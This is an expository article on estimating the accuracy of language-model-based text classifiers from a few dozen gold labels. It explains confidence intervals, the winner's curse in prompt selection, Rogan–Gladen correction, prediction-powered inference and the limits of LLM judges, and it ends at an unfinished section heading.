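# Estimating the accuracy of classifiers built on large language models from few labels

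## The problem of measuring a classifier with a few dozen labels

Text classification means sorting documents into a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label a comment as toxic or harmless, match a bank customer's message to one of 77 kinds of request, or decide whether a news story is about sport or business. For decades, people usually built classifiers by paying annotators to label several thousand examples, training a statistical model on most of them, and testing it on the rest. With a large language model, someone can now describe each class in a sentence and have a working classifier the same afternoon without labelling anything, but they then have no labelled examples to test it on.

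The test then relies on a small number of gold labels, which are labels the evaluator trusts as correct, usually because a knowledgeable person assigned them. People make mistakes, so even these labels can be wrong, which complicates the test. A typical project has a labelled set of 20 to a few hundred documents and an unlabelled pool of thousands more, for which only the classifier's outputs are available. The simplest method is to ignore the pool and report how often the classifier is right on the labelled set. This is called the labelled-only estimate, and it is the baseline that more sophisticated methods have to improve on.

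### Three ways to get a classifier out of a language model

The quickest way to build a classifier is to prompt a language model with a text and the names of the classes, optionally with a definition of each, and have it return one of the names. This is called a zero-shot classifier because the prompt contains no labeled examples. Since September 2026, several companies have also offered models built only for this task, which researchers call typed decision models. The best known, TypeSafe's Jev, takes a text and up to 255 named options and returns a probability for each.

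A more traditional way is to train a small model on embeddings. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The language model stays frozen, and the labelled examples are used to fit a simple model, such as a logistic regression, on the embeddings. The embeddings can come from an open model that anyone can download or from a closed one whose owner sells them online. For example, *Unibuc* (2026), an entry to a contest on detecting machine-written text, fitted four standard classifiers on embeddings from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and combined their predictions by voting.

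Fine-tuning changes the language model itself. One way is to add a new final layer with one output per class, as the same team did with open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Another is to train the model to generate the correct label as text. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) takes this second approach, using a single capital letter for each class.

Fine-tuning is usually the most accurate of the three when labels are plentiful. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), fine-tuned models of the small BERT family matched or beat prompted models at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the classifiers from 24 published papers with Jev. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the original on 12 of 46 test sets, but on just 4 of the 38 where the original had been trained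 on the task's own labels.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, counted how many training labels a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a widely used small model, needs to overtake Jev. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 labels on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of requests to a digital assistant. On another set of requests, it never clearly overtook Jev. A larger open model with light fine-tuning did better, passing Jev with at most 100 labels on two of the five datasets. For tabular data, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, estimated that a zero-shot prompt is worth up to about 16 labelled examples, and only on simpler datasets.

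A project with 60 gold labels could use them for training and gain some accuracy on some tasks, but it would then have none left for testing. It is often better to use them to test a zero-shot classifier.

### What there is to measure

Suppose a zero-shot classifier sorts 100 comments into toxic and not toxic, and a person has given each one a gold label. The counts of each combination of predicted and gold label form a confusion table.

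| | Classifier: toxic | Classifier: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: toxic | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Gold label: not toxic | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

- **Accuracy** is the share of all comments that the classifier gets right: (17 + 72) / 100, or 89%. A program that called every comment harmless would reach 80%, so accuracy alone can flatter a useless classifier.
- **Sensitivity**, also known as recall, is the share of the truly toxic comments that it catches: 17 / 20, or 85%.
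- **Specificity** is the share of the harmless comments that it leaves alone: 72 / 80, or 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of its "toxic" verdicts that are right: 17 / 25, or 68%.

Many papers fold precision and recall into one number, F1, their harmonic mean. Here it is 0.76.

Two further measures need a score for each comment, not just a verdict. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Treating the verdicts in the table as scores of one or zero gives an AUC of 0.875, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Finer scores could also rank comments that received the same verdict, which would usually raise the AUC.

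Calibration error measures the gap between a classifier's stated probabilities and how often its verdicts are correct. Suppose the classifier attached 90% to each of its 25 "toxic" verdicts, of which 68% were correct, and 98% to each of its 75 "not toxic" verdicts, of which 96% were correct. The gaps would be 22 points and 2 points, and their average, weighted by the number of comments, would be 7 points. Real scores take many values, so the evaluator first groups verdicts of similar confidence into bins and then averages the gaps over the bins.

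### The kind of output decides what can be done with it

A language model can output a label alone, a label with a stated confidence, or a probability for every class. Trained classifiers usually output probabilities. A zero-shot classifier's output depends on the prompt and on whether the provider lets customers see the model's internal probabilities.

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares methods for getting a confidence score from a prompted model, using eleven open models and five datasets with 3 to 151 classes. The simplest methods ask the model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or on a five-step scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". Another asks the same question ten times with some randomness and counts how often the most frequent answer appears. P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether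 it is correct, and uses the probability of the word "True" as the confidence. The remaining methods restrict the model to the permitted class names, read the probability of each name token by token, and rescale so that the classes sum to one. The averages below leave out the two weakest models. AUC here measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
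|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label, taken as 100% sure | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated on a five-step scale, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Probabilities of the full class names | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Probabilities of letters standing for classes | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |

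Accuracy hardly differs between methods, except that replacing class names with letters lowers it by several points. The internal probabilities are much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The five-step scale has the smallest calibration error but is a poor guide to which answers are wrong, so choosing a method by calibration alone would be a mistake. Cook and Song used one prompt per method and dataset and did not recalibrate. Recalibrating on a small labelled set would probably improve the calibration figures.

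Averaging a model's stated probabilities over the unlabelled pool is not a safe substitute for gold labels. The average would equal the accuracy if the probabilities were well calibrated, but with these calibration errors of 15 to 28 points, it could be badly wrong. Jev did better in the same comparison, at 8.6 points, and the best pairing of an open model and a method reached 5.3, though that was the lowest of more than 300 pairings. Even a model with a low average error can be poorly calibrated on a particular project. Iqbal and colleagues measured a calibration error of 28 points for Jev on a hate-speech dataset.

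The classifier's output limits the choice of evaluation method. A classifier that outputs only labels can be evaluated on accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Its labels can also be used in methods that compare several classifiers, such as majority vote or the Dawid–Skene model (1979), which infers each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement. AUC and calibration error require scores, as does Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME), which Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*. SSME uses the logarithms of the ratios between each classifier's probabilities for all the classes.

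Rounding can also cause problems, because Jev rounds probabilities to two decimals, so very small ones become zero, which has no logarithm. Šuppa and Kopčan had a related problem with a method that turns probabilities into a short list of possible answers, with a guarantee that the list will almost always contain the right one. On a test with 150 kinds of request, rounding gave the right answer a probability of zero on 1.8% of the items used for tuning, more than the 1% the method allowed. The method therefore put every possible answer on every list, which made the lists useless, although Jev's top answer was right 92.6% of the time.

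### What 20 labels can tell

If a prompt gets 17 of 20 gold labels right, the labelled-only estimate of its accuracy is 85%. But a classifier that is right only 70% of the time would also get 17 or more right in about 11% of samples of 20, so the estimate needs an interval.

The textbook interval, named after Abraham Wald, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where one standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it runs from 69% to 101%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. For a classifier that gets all 20 right, it shrinks to the single point 100%, which wrongly implies that 20 labels leave no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, partly because they shrink this way when accuracy is near 0 or 1.

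The Wilson interval behaves much better. It consists of all the true accuracies under which the observed score would not be surprising. With k right answers out of n, p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z √(np(1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²).

The midpoint is roughly the accuracy you would get by adding four imaginary labelled cases, two that the classifier got right and two that it got wrong. For 17 out of 20, the midpoint is 79.4% and the half-width is 15.4 points, so the interval runs from about 64% to 95%. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. With a score of 17 out of 20, 20 labels are too few to distinguish a classifier that gets more than a third of its cases wrong from one that gets a twentieth wrong, a difference that matters for most purposes.

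Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, used simulations to measure how often different 95% intervals contain the true value. Below 50 labels and at high accuracy, Wald intervals often contained it less than 90% of the time, and in some settings 60% or less. The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals stayed near or above 95%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong data with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the labelled set many times and produced intervals that were too narrow in nearly every setting. For F1, which is not a simple proportion and has no Wilson formula, Anglin adds one imaginary case to each cell of the confusion table before resampling. With this change, bootstrap intervals contained the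 true value about 95% of the time.

Better formulas bring the interval's coverage closer to its stated level, but only more labels make it narrower, and halving its width takes about four times as many. At a true accuracy of 85%, Anglin reports that the Agresti–Coull interval needs 51 labels for plus or minus 10 points, 199 for 5 points and 786 for 2.5. For plus or minus 2 points, the usual approximation, z²p(1 − p)/h² with h the half-width, gives 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0004, or about 1,200 labels.

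Some measures use only part of the labels. In the confusion table above, sensitivity is estimated from the 20 toxic comments alone, so 100 labels still leave it somewhere between 64% and 95%, and this range widens as the class gets rarer. Datasets also often contain several documents by the same author, and a classifier that gets one of them wrong tends to get others wrong too, so each label adds less information. Anglin corrects for this with the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of texts per author and ρ measures how alike the classifier's results are within one author. With ten comments from each of ten people and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 100 labels carry about as much information as 53 independent ones.

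### Labels that chose the prompt cannot also test it

All these intervals assume that the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at the labels. In practice, people try a prompt, look at the score, change the wording and try again. They are then using the same labels to choose the prompt and to estimate its accuracy, so the estimate tends to be too high.

If ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 80% and are all scored on the same 50 labels, each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 8.7 points here. The winning prompt will therefore appear to be about 89% accurate, although its true accuracy is 80%. A 95% interval around the winning score does not correct for this, because its formula ignores that the prompt was chosen as the best of ten.

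Ten wordings of the same instruction, given to the same model, will fail on many of the same texts, so their errors are not independent. If the sample contains easy texts, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't affect which prompt wins. Only the error specific to each prompt inflates the winner's score. If the correlation between the prompts' errors is r, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), to about 6 points at a correlation of 0.5 and about 4 points at 0.8. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives a more general formula that also lets the prompts differ in true accuracy, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points and the errors are independent, the formula gives the winner a true accuracy about 5 points above the average prompt's, and a score about 6.5 points too high. It is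 then still sensible to pick the winner, but not to quote its score as its accuracy.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, scored four rewrites per round on a fixed set of labelled items, and kept the best one if it improved the score. They then checked the outcome on 600 items not used for choosing. With 16 items for choosing, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points too high. On one task, sorting bank customers' messages, the measured gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, but true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from no change. GEPA, an off-the-shelf prompt optimizer, did no better on this task. With 16 items, its measured gain was 18.8 points, but its true gain was 1.2 points.

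These are automated searches over many rounds, so someone who tries three wordings by hand will fool themselves less. But the mechanism is the same, and it applies equally to choosing a model or a cut-off score. According to Arawjo, systems that use language models to grade other models' output rarely use separate labels for tuning and checking the grader.

The solution is to test on labels that were not used to choose the instruction. In Hu and Tang's runs, scoring the first and last instruction on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is sampling noise, and it is still about as large as the gains people hope to find. If a project has only 50 labels, using 25 to choose and 25 to test leaves too few for either. An alternative that needs fewer labels is to use a single prompt fixed in advance. Šuppa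 and Kopčan wrote one question per task from the published definitions of the classes and fixed it before sending any test item to the model. A project that works this way can keep every label for the test, but its prompt may not be the best one.

### The set-up that the methods share

Nearly all attempts to improve on the labelled-only estimate start from the same setup, which Shanmugam and colleagues describe formally. It consists of one or more existing classifiers, a small labelled set, and a much larger unlabelled set from the same population. The classifiers have already run on every example in both sets. In their experiments, Shanmugam and colleagues use 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones.

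A developer may want to know a classifier's accuracy, sensitivity, AUC or calibration error. Calibration error is particularly hard to estimate from the labelled set alone, because the labels have to be divided into bins by the classifier's stated confidence. With 20 labels and ten bins, there are about two labels in each. If a classifier is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, a bin with two labels will show an accuracy of 100%, 50% or 0%, and the measured gap between confidence and accuracy will average 16 percentage points even though the true gap is zero.

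A social scientist or a content moderator more often wants to know the true share of a class, such as the fraction of all comments that are toxic. In the confusion table, the classifier called 25% of the comments toxic, but the true figure was 20%. It caught 85% of the toxic comments (17% of all comments) and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest (another 8%). Running the classifier on a million more comments would make the 25% figure very precise but no closer to 20%. A larger pool reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged, and estimating that bias requires the gold labels.

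Much depends on the assumption that both samples come from the same population. It holds if the evaluator labels documents drawn at random from the pool, but fails if the labelled set consists of last year's documents or of those that somebody found easy to decide. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank where one message in ten is a complaint until a service outage makes it four in ten. Some measures change even though the classifier and the way people complain stay the same. If the share of toxic comments in the example fell from 20% to 5%, sensitivity and specificity would stay at 85% and 90%, but precision would drop from 68% to 31%, because false alarms from the many harmless comments would outnumber the toxic comments correctly flagged.

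## Theory of correcting cheap labels with a few trusted ones

Gold labels are trustworthy but scarce, so an estimate based on them alone is noisy. A second language model can cheaply give the whole pool what statisticians call proxy labels, but some of them will be wrong. Several methods use the gold labels to measure the error in the proxy labels and then correct for it.

To score a classifier this way, the evaluator has the second model, often called a judge, label every document in the labelled set and the pool. For each of the classifier's answers, Y is 1 if the answer matches the gold label and 0 if not. Its proxy, F, is 1 if the answer matches the judge's label and 0 if not. The accuracy θ is the average of Y over the whole population. The evaluator knows both Y and F for the n labelled documents, but only F for the N documents in the pool. The same formulas can estimate the share of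 a class, such as toxic comments. Y is then 1 if a comment is truly toxic, and F is 1 if the classifier labels it toxic.

Suppose a two-class classifier is right 80% of the time, and a judge model used as a proxy recognises a fraction s = 90% of its right answers and t = 70% of its wrong ones. With two classes, s and t are also the judge's own accuracy on the documents the classifier gets right and wrong, respectively. Here the judge is less accurate where the classifier fails, so the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

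### The uncorrected proxy average

The cheapest estimate is p, the share of the pool that the proxy marks as right. On average it equals

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t).

In the example, p is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. The proxy wrongly fails 8% of all answers and wrongly passes 6%, so its bias is −2 points.

The bias is small here only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel at this accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge with exactly these error rates. Its bias changes sign at a true accuracy of (1 − t)/(2 − s − t), which is 75%. Measured accuracy is too high below that point and too low above it. A classifier that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 87%, so a true gap of 45 points would appear as 27.

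*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the dilemma with a made-up question-answering system whose true accuracy is 73.3%. With 100 human ratings, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 82%. With 5,000 automatic ratings, the estimate is much more precise, but it centres on 70% and practically rules out the true value.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

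Epidemiologists had this problem long before language models. A screening test misses some sick people and alarms some healthy ones, so the share of positive tests is not the share of sick people. Rogan and Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It solves the equation above for θ:

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

In the example, this is 0.48 / 0.60, or 80%. In the earlier confusion table for toxic comments, the classifier flagged 25% of comments, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The formula gives 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%, which matches the true share.

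The evaluator has to estimate s and t from the labelled set. With 50 labels and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the estimate of t comes from about ten documents. The division then magnifies any error, here by a factor of 1/0.6. If s + t equals 1, the proxy is as likely to pass a wrong answer as a right one, and the denominator is zero. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the proxy then carries no information about the true rate.

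With a very large pool, the variance of the estimate is about

[θs(1 − s) + (1 − θ)t(1 − t)] / [n(s + t − 1)²].

For 50 labels this gives a standard error of 8.0 points, compared with 5.7 points for the labelled-only estimate, so in this example the correction is worse than ignoring the proxy. Lee and colleagues calculated that a proxy that recognises right and wrong answers equally well must do so at least 85% of the time to help with any classifier at all, and about 93% of the time to help with one that is right 90% of the time.

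### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, or PPI, in 2023. It doesn't estimate s and t. It measures the proxy's average error on the labelled set and removes it from the pool average:

PPI estimate = (average of F over the pool) + (average of Y − F over the labelled set).

Suppose 50 gold labels turn out like this:

| | Proxy: right | Proxy: wrong | Total |
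|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: right | 38 | 4 | 42 |
| Gold label: wrong | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The classifier is right on 84% of the labelled documents, and the proxy marks 80% of them as right. In the pool, the proxy marks 78% as right. PPI gives 78% + (84% − 80%) = 82%. Equivalently, PPI subtracts 2 points from the labelled-only estimate of 84%, because the proxy's figure is 2 points higher on the labelled set than on the pool. That difference suggests that the labelled documents happened to be a little easy.

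The estimate is unbiased however bad the proxy F is. It adds the average of F over the pool and subtracts the average of F over the labelled set. If the labelled documents are a random sample from the same population, these two averages have the same expected value, so they cancel in expectation and leave the average of Y. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) considers this the method's central strength, because nobody can describe the errors of a large model well enough to build a correct statistical model of them.

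The argument requires the proxy to be fixed before anyone uses the gold labels. If someone rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 50 labels, the proxy's measured error will be too small, for the same reason that the best of ten prompts looks better than it is. The argument also requires the labelled examples to be a random sample of the pool. Suppose an evaluator deliberately builds a labelled set in which the classifier is wrong half the time. The proxy overstates the classifier's accuracy by 10 points on that set but understates it by 2 points in the pool. PPI would subtract 10 points from the proxy's estimate of 78% and report 68% for a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

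A bad proxy makes the PPI estimate less precise. With a very large pool, the estimate's variance is the variance of Y − F divided by n. In the example, this gives a standard error of 5.3 points, slightly below the labelled-only estimate's 5.7. If each proxy answer were a coin toss, the standard error would rise to 9.1 points. The PPI estimate would still be right on average, but it would be less precise than the labelled-only estimate.

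### A weight for the proxy

*PPI++* (2023), by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, deals with this by giving the proxy a weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = (average of Y over the labelled set) + λ × (average of F over the pool − average of F over the labelled set).

A weight of 0 gives the labelled-only estimate and a weight of 1 gives PPI. The two averages of F still cancel, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) restates for the evaluation of language models. Its variance is

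[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ²(1 + n/N) Var(F)] / n,

which is a parabola in λ. The lowest point is at

λ* = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) Var(F)].

At λ = 0, the parabola equals the variance of the labelled-only estimate, so its minimum cannot be higher than that. This is why the tuned method does no worse than the labelled-only estimate in large samples, where there are enough labels to estimate λ* accurately. The formula also shows that, with a very large pool, plain PPI beats the labelled-only estimate only if λ* is above one half. In the example λ* is 0.56, which is why PPI gained so little.

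When verdicts are only right or wrong, a more intuitive calculation gives the same estimate. In the labelled set above, the classifier was right on 38 of the 40 answers that the proxy passed (95%) and on 4 of the 10 that it failed (40%). The difference between these shares, 0.55, is the estimate of λ* for a large pool. In the pool, the proxy passes 78% and fails 22%, so the estimate is 0.78 × 95% + 0.22 × 40%, or 82.9%. Hofer and colleagues use the term "chain-rule estimates" for estimates built from such conditional shares, and recommend them for prompted judges that return only labels.

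*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces PPI to the difference estimator of survey sampling. λ* is the slope from an ordinary regression of Y on F. Survey statisticians use the same slope in the generalised regression estimator, but they rarely treat it as something to tune. Reporting λ* is useful because a value near zero shows that the proxy is not helping.

### Which estimator is most precise

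The table compares the methods on the 50 labels above, with a very large pool. The standard errors come from the true rates of the example, not from this one sample.

| Method | Estimate from this sample | Standard error | Gold labels that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | 84.0% | 5.7 points | 50 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80.9% | 8.0 points | 25 |
| PPI | 82.0% | 5.3 points | 57 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 82.9% | 4.6 points | 75 |

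The last column is the effective sample size. Rogan–Gladen comes closest to the true 80% in this sample by chance, but over many samples it would have the largest errors.

This order holds beyond the example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the proxy is better than chance but not perfect. Rogan–Gladen does worse because it uses the labelled set only to estimate s and t, and discards the fact that 42 of the 50 answers were right. This loss is greatest for weak proxies, because the variance contains the factor 1/(s + t − 1)².

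Chen and colleagues also proved that PPI++ with the best weight is efficient when Y and F take only two values, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples without further assumptions. Fitting θ, s and t jointly by maximum likelihood gives the same large-sample variance. If the proxy gives graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, a single weight can leave the variance larger than necessary, because the chance that an answer is right may not rise linearly with the score. Fitting a flexible curve to that relationship can then narrow the interval further.

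Rogan–Gladen keeps one advantage, which Lee and colleagues stress. It needs only s and t to be the same in both sets, so the share of right answers may differ. In the labelled set where the classifier was wrong half the time, PPI reported 68%, but Rogan–Gladen would still give 80% on average. This helps when a project reuses old labels on a pool whose mix of classes has changed, but not if the new documents are also harder to judge, because then s and t change too. For a fresh random sample, PPI++ is clearly better in theory.

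### The weight has to come from the same few labels

The guarantee that PPI++ has no higher variance than the labelled-only estimate holds in large samples, but people want it most when labels are scarce. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact variance of a cross-fitted version for any number of labels and a very large pool. This version splits the labels into halves, estimates the weight λ on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. If the proxy is unrelated to the truth, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight is never exactly zero. The variance is then 1 + 2/(n − 2) times that of the labelled-only estimate, where n is the number of labels. This is an increase of 11% with 20 labels and 4% with 50.

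For normally distributed data, the proxy's correlation with the truth must be above 1/√(n/2 − 2) for cross-fitted PPI++ to help at all. That is 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.21 with 50. The correlation in the running example is 0.58, comfortably above both. For right-or-wrong data the exact formula is more complicated, and it gives these effective sample sizes for the example:

| Gold labels | If the best weight were known | With the weight estimated by cross-fitting |
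|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 22 |
| 50 | 75 | 65 |
| 100 | 151 | 140 |
| 200 | 301 | 290 |

With 20 labels, almost the whole gain goes into paying for the weight. With 100 or more, the cost hardly matters.

Most people skip the splitting and use all the labels both to set λ and to form the estimate. This introduces a small bias, about 0.6 points in the example with 50 labels. The interval is a more serious problem, because the usual formula treats the estimated λ as if it had been fixed in advance. Mani and colleagues show that this formula always gives a smaller variance than the labelled-only formula, even when the true variance is larger. On protein-structure data with 20 labels, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than labelled-only intervals did.

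Standard PPI intervals are Wald intervals and share their faults in small samples. If the proxy's label happens to match the gold label on all 20 labelled documents, Y − F is always zero, and the plain PPI interval includes no uncertainty from the labelled set. Chen and colleagues compute their intervals on the log-odds scale, which keeps them between 0 and 100%, but that doesn't help when the estimated variance is zero. Below about 50 labels, a Wilson interval for the labelled-only estimate may be safer to report.

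### The ceiling on what a proxy can add

Even with an unlimited pool and the best weight, the gain has a limit. The smallest variance that PPI++ can reach is (1 − ρ²) times that of the labelled-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between Y and F. The effective sample size therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). For right-or-wrong verdicts,

ρ² = [θ / (1 − θ)] × (s − p)² / [p(1 − p)].

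In the example, this is 4 × 0.12² / (0.78 × 0.22), or about 0.34. The factor is therefore 1/0.66, or about 1.5, which is why 50 labels were worth about 75 in the tables above. With a pool of 1,000 documents, the 50 labels are already worth 73, so labelling a million more documents with the judge would add almost nothing.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this ceiling applies to every unbiased estimator that uses only the verdicts Y and F. A method can exceed it by using more information, such as the text of the documents or graded scores from the judge, or by making assumptions that could introduce bias.

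Under the main theorem, ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the tested classifier is right, so the gain is at most a factor of two. In a two-class task, the judge's rate of agreement is its own accuracy, so the theorem covers every case where the judge is no more accurate than the classifier it is judging.

Such a judge helps so little because at least half of the answers it marks as wrong are right, and those verdicts were supposed to find the classifier's errors. The agreement rate counts right answers that the judge passes and wrong answers that it fails. The accuracy counts all right answers, whether the judge passes or fails them. Right answers that the judge passes count toward both rates, so if the agreement rate is no higher than the accuracy, the judge must fail at least as many right answers as wrong ones. For any particular classifier,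 the algebra gives a slightly lower limit of twice its accuracy, or a factor of 1.6 for a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

The next table uses the formula for ρ² to show the gain from judges that are equally accurate on the classifier's right and wrong answers.

| Judge's accuracy | Classifier 60% accurate | Classifier 80% accurate | Classifier 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
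| 90% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 5.1 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 24 | 17 | 5.6 |

A given judge adds less when the classifier is better. A judge with an accuracy of 90% nearly triples the value of each label for a poor classifier, but raises it by only a third for an excellent one. Mistakes that the judge shares with the classifier also reduce the gain. In the running example, the judge is right 86% of the time, more often than the classifier, so the factor-two theorem doesn't apply. The gain is still only a factor of 1.5, because the judge misses 30% of the classifier's errors.

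The limit is less restrictive for classifiers than for the newest language models, which Dorner and colleagues were mainly concerned with. A project that runs a small, cheap classifier on millions of documents can afford a much stronger model as a judge on a few thousand. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the classifier's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε, which is four for a judge with half as many errors. Judging may also be easier than the task. On the public benchmarks that Dorner and colleagues tried, right-or-wrong verdicts gave a gain of more than a factor of two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

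### High agreement guarantees very little

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge's rate of agreement with human labels restricts its bias surprisingly little, although people often defend a judge by reporting agreement of 85% or 90%. At an agreement rate r, the bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. For example, a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time overstates a classifier's accuracy by 10 points if all its mistakes are passing wrong answers. The bias can also differ between classifiers. A judge with 90% agreement could overrate one classifier by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so its ranking is certain to be right only if their true accuracies differ by more than 20 points. To guarantee the right ranking of classifiers that are two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each of them.

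This is a worst case, but a natural situation comes close to it. Suppose a two-class judge is right on 80% of documents, and several better classifiers are right on all of those documents and some others. A classifier that is right 90% of the time agrees with the judge on the 80% that both get right and the 10% that both get wrong, so the judge scores it at 90%. A classifier that is right 95% of the time scores 80% + 5%, or 85%, and a perfect classifier scores 80%. Each of the judge's errors that a classifier avoids adds a disagreement with the judge, so the ranking is exactly reversed. Real classifiers do not fit this pattern exactly, but better ones tend to be right on most of the documents that worse ones get right.

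High agreement also doesn't mean that the proxy will reduce the number of gold labels needed. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, and a proxy passes 95% of its answers at random. The proxy's verdicts match the truth by chance on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the documents. The proxy's average is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so they do not increase the effective sample size. An evaluator could not exploit the lack of bias either, because confirming it takes as many gold labels as measuring the accuracy directly. The numbers worth reporting are s and t, because together with the accuracy they determine both the bias and the gain.

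### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Accuracy and class shares are simple averages, but many of the measures that people want are not. Sensitivity is a ratio whose denominator, the number of truly toxic comments, is unknown in the pool. AUC compares pairs of documents. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend PPI to such measures. The recipe has the same shape as before:

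1. Compute the measure on the labelled set with gold labels.
2. Compute it again on the labelled set, this time treating the proxy labels as the truth.
3. Compute it on all the documents, again treating the proxy labels as the truth.
4. Take the result of step 3 minus that of step 2, multiply it by a weight, and add it to the result of step 1.

If a classifier's sensitivity is 85% by the gold labels, 88% by the proxy labels on the same documents, and 84% by the proxy labels on all documents, a weight of 0.5 gives an estimate of 85% + 0.5 × (84% − 88%), or 83%. The proxy label may also be a probability, in which case a comment with a 70% chance of being toxic counts as 0.7 of a toxic comment and 0.3 of a harmless one.

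The best weight depends on how much each document affects the measure, which is given by an influence function. For sensitivity, a harmless comment has no influence, while a toxic one raises the estimate if the classifier catches it and lowers it if the classifier misses it. The best weight is the slope from a regression of the documents' influence under the gold labels on their influence under the proxy labels. In large samples, the estimate using this weight is at least as precise as the labelled-only estimate.

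A separate judge therefore isn't always necessary. Zou and colleagues show that a classifier's own scores can serve as the proxy when measuring its sensitivity, false positive rate or AUC, and that the gain tends to be larger when the scores are good. The scores have to be graded. If the classifier's yes-or-no verdicts were treated as the truth, its sensitivity would be 100% on any set of documents, and steps 2 and 3 would cancel exactly. The same happens with the mean squared error of the scores, which is always zero when the scores are compared with themselves, so the evaluator needs a second model to measure it.

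These guarantees again apply to large samples, and the simulations supporting them used 1,000 labels. With 50 labels and a class that makes up a fifth of the documents, sensitivity and the weight are both estimated from the same ten or so gold labels. The finite-sample results of Mani and colleagues cover only averages, but they suggest caution about a weight estimated from so few labels.

### Working out the number of labels in advance

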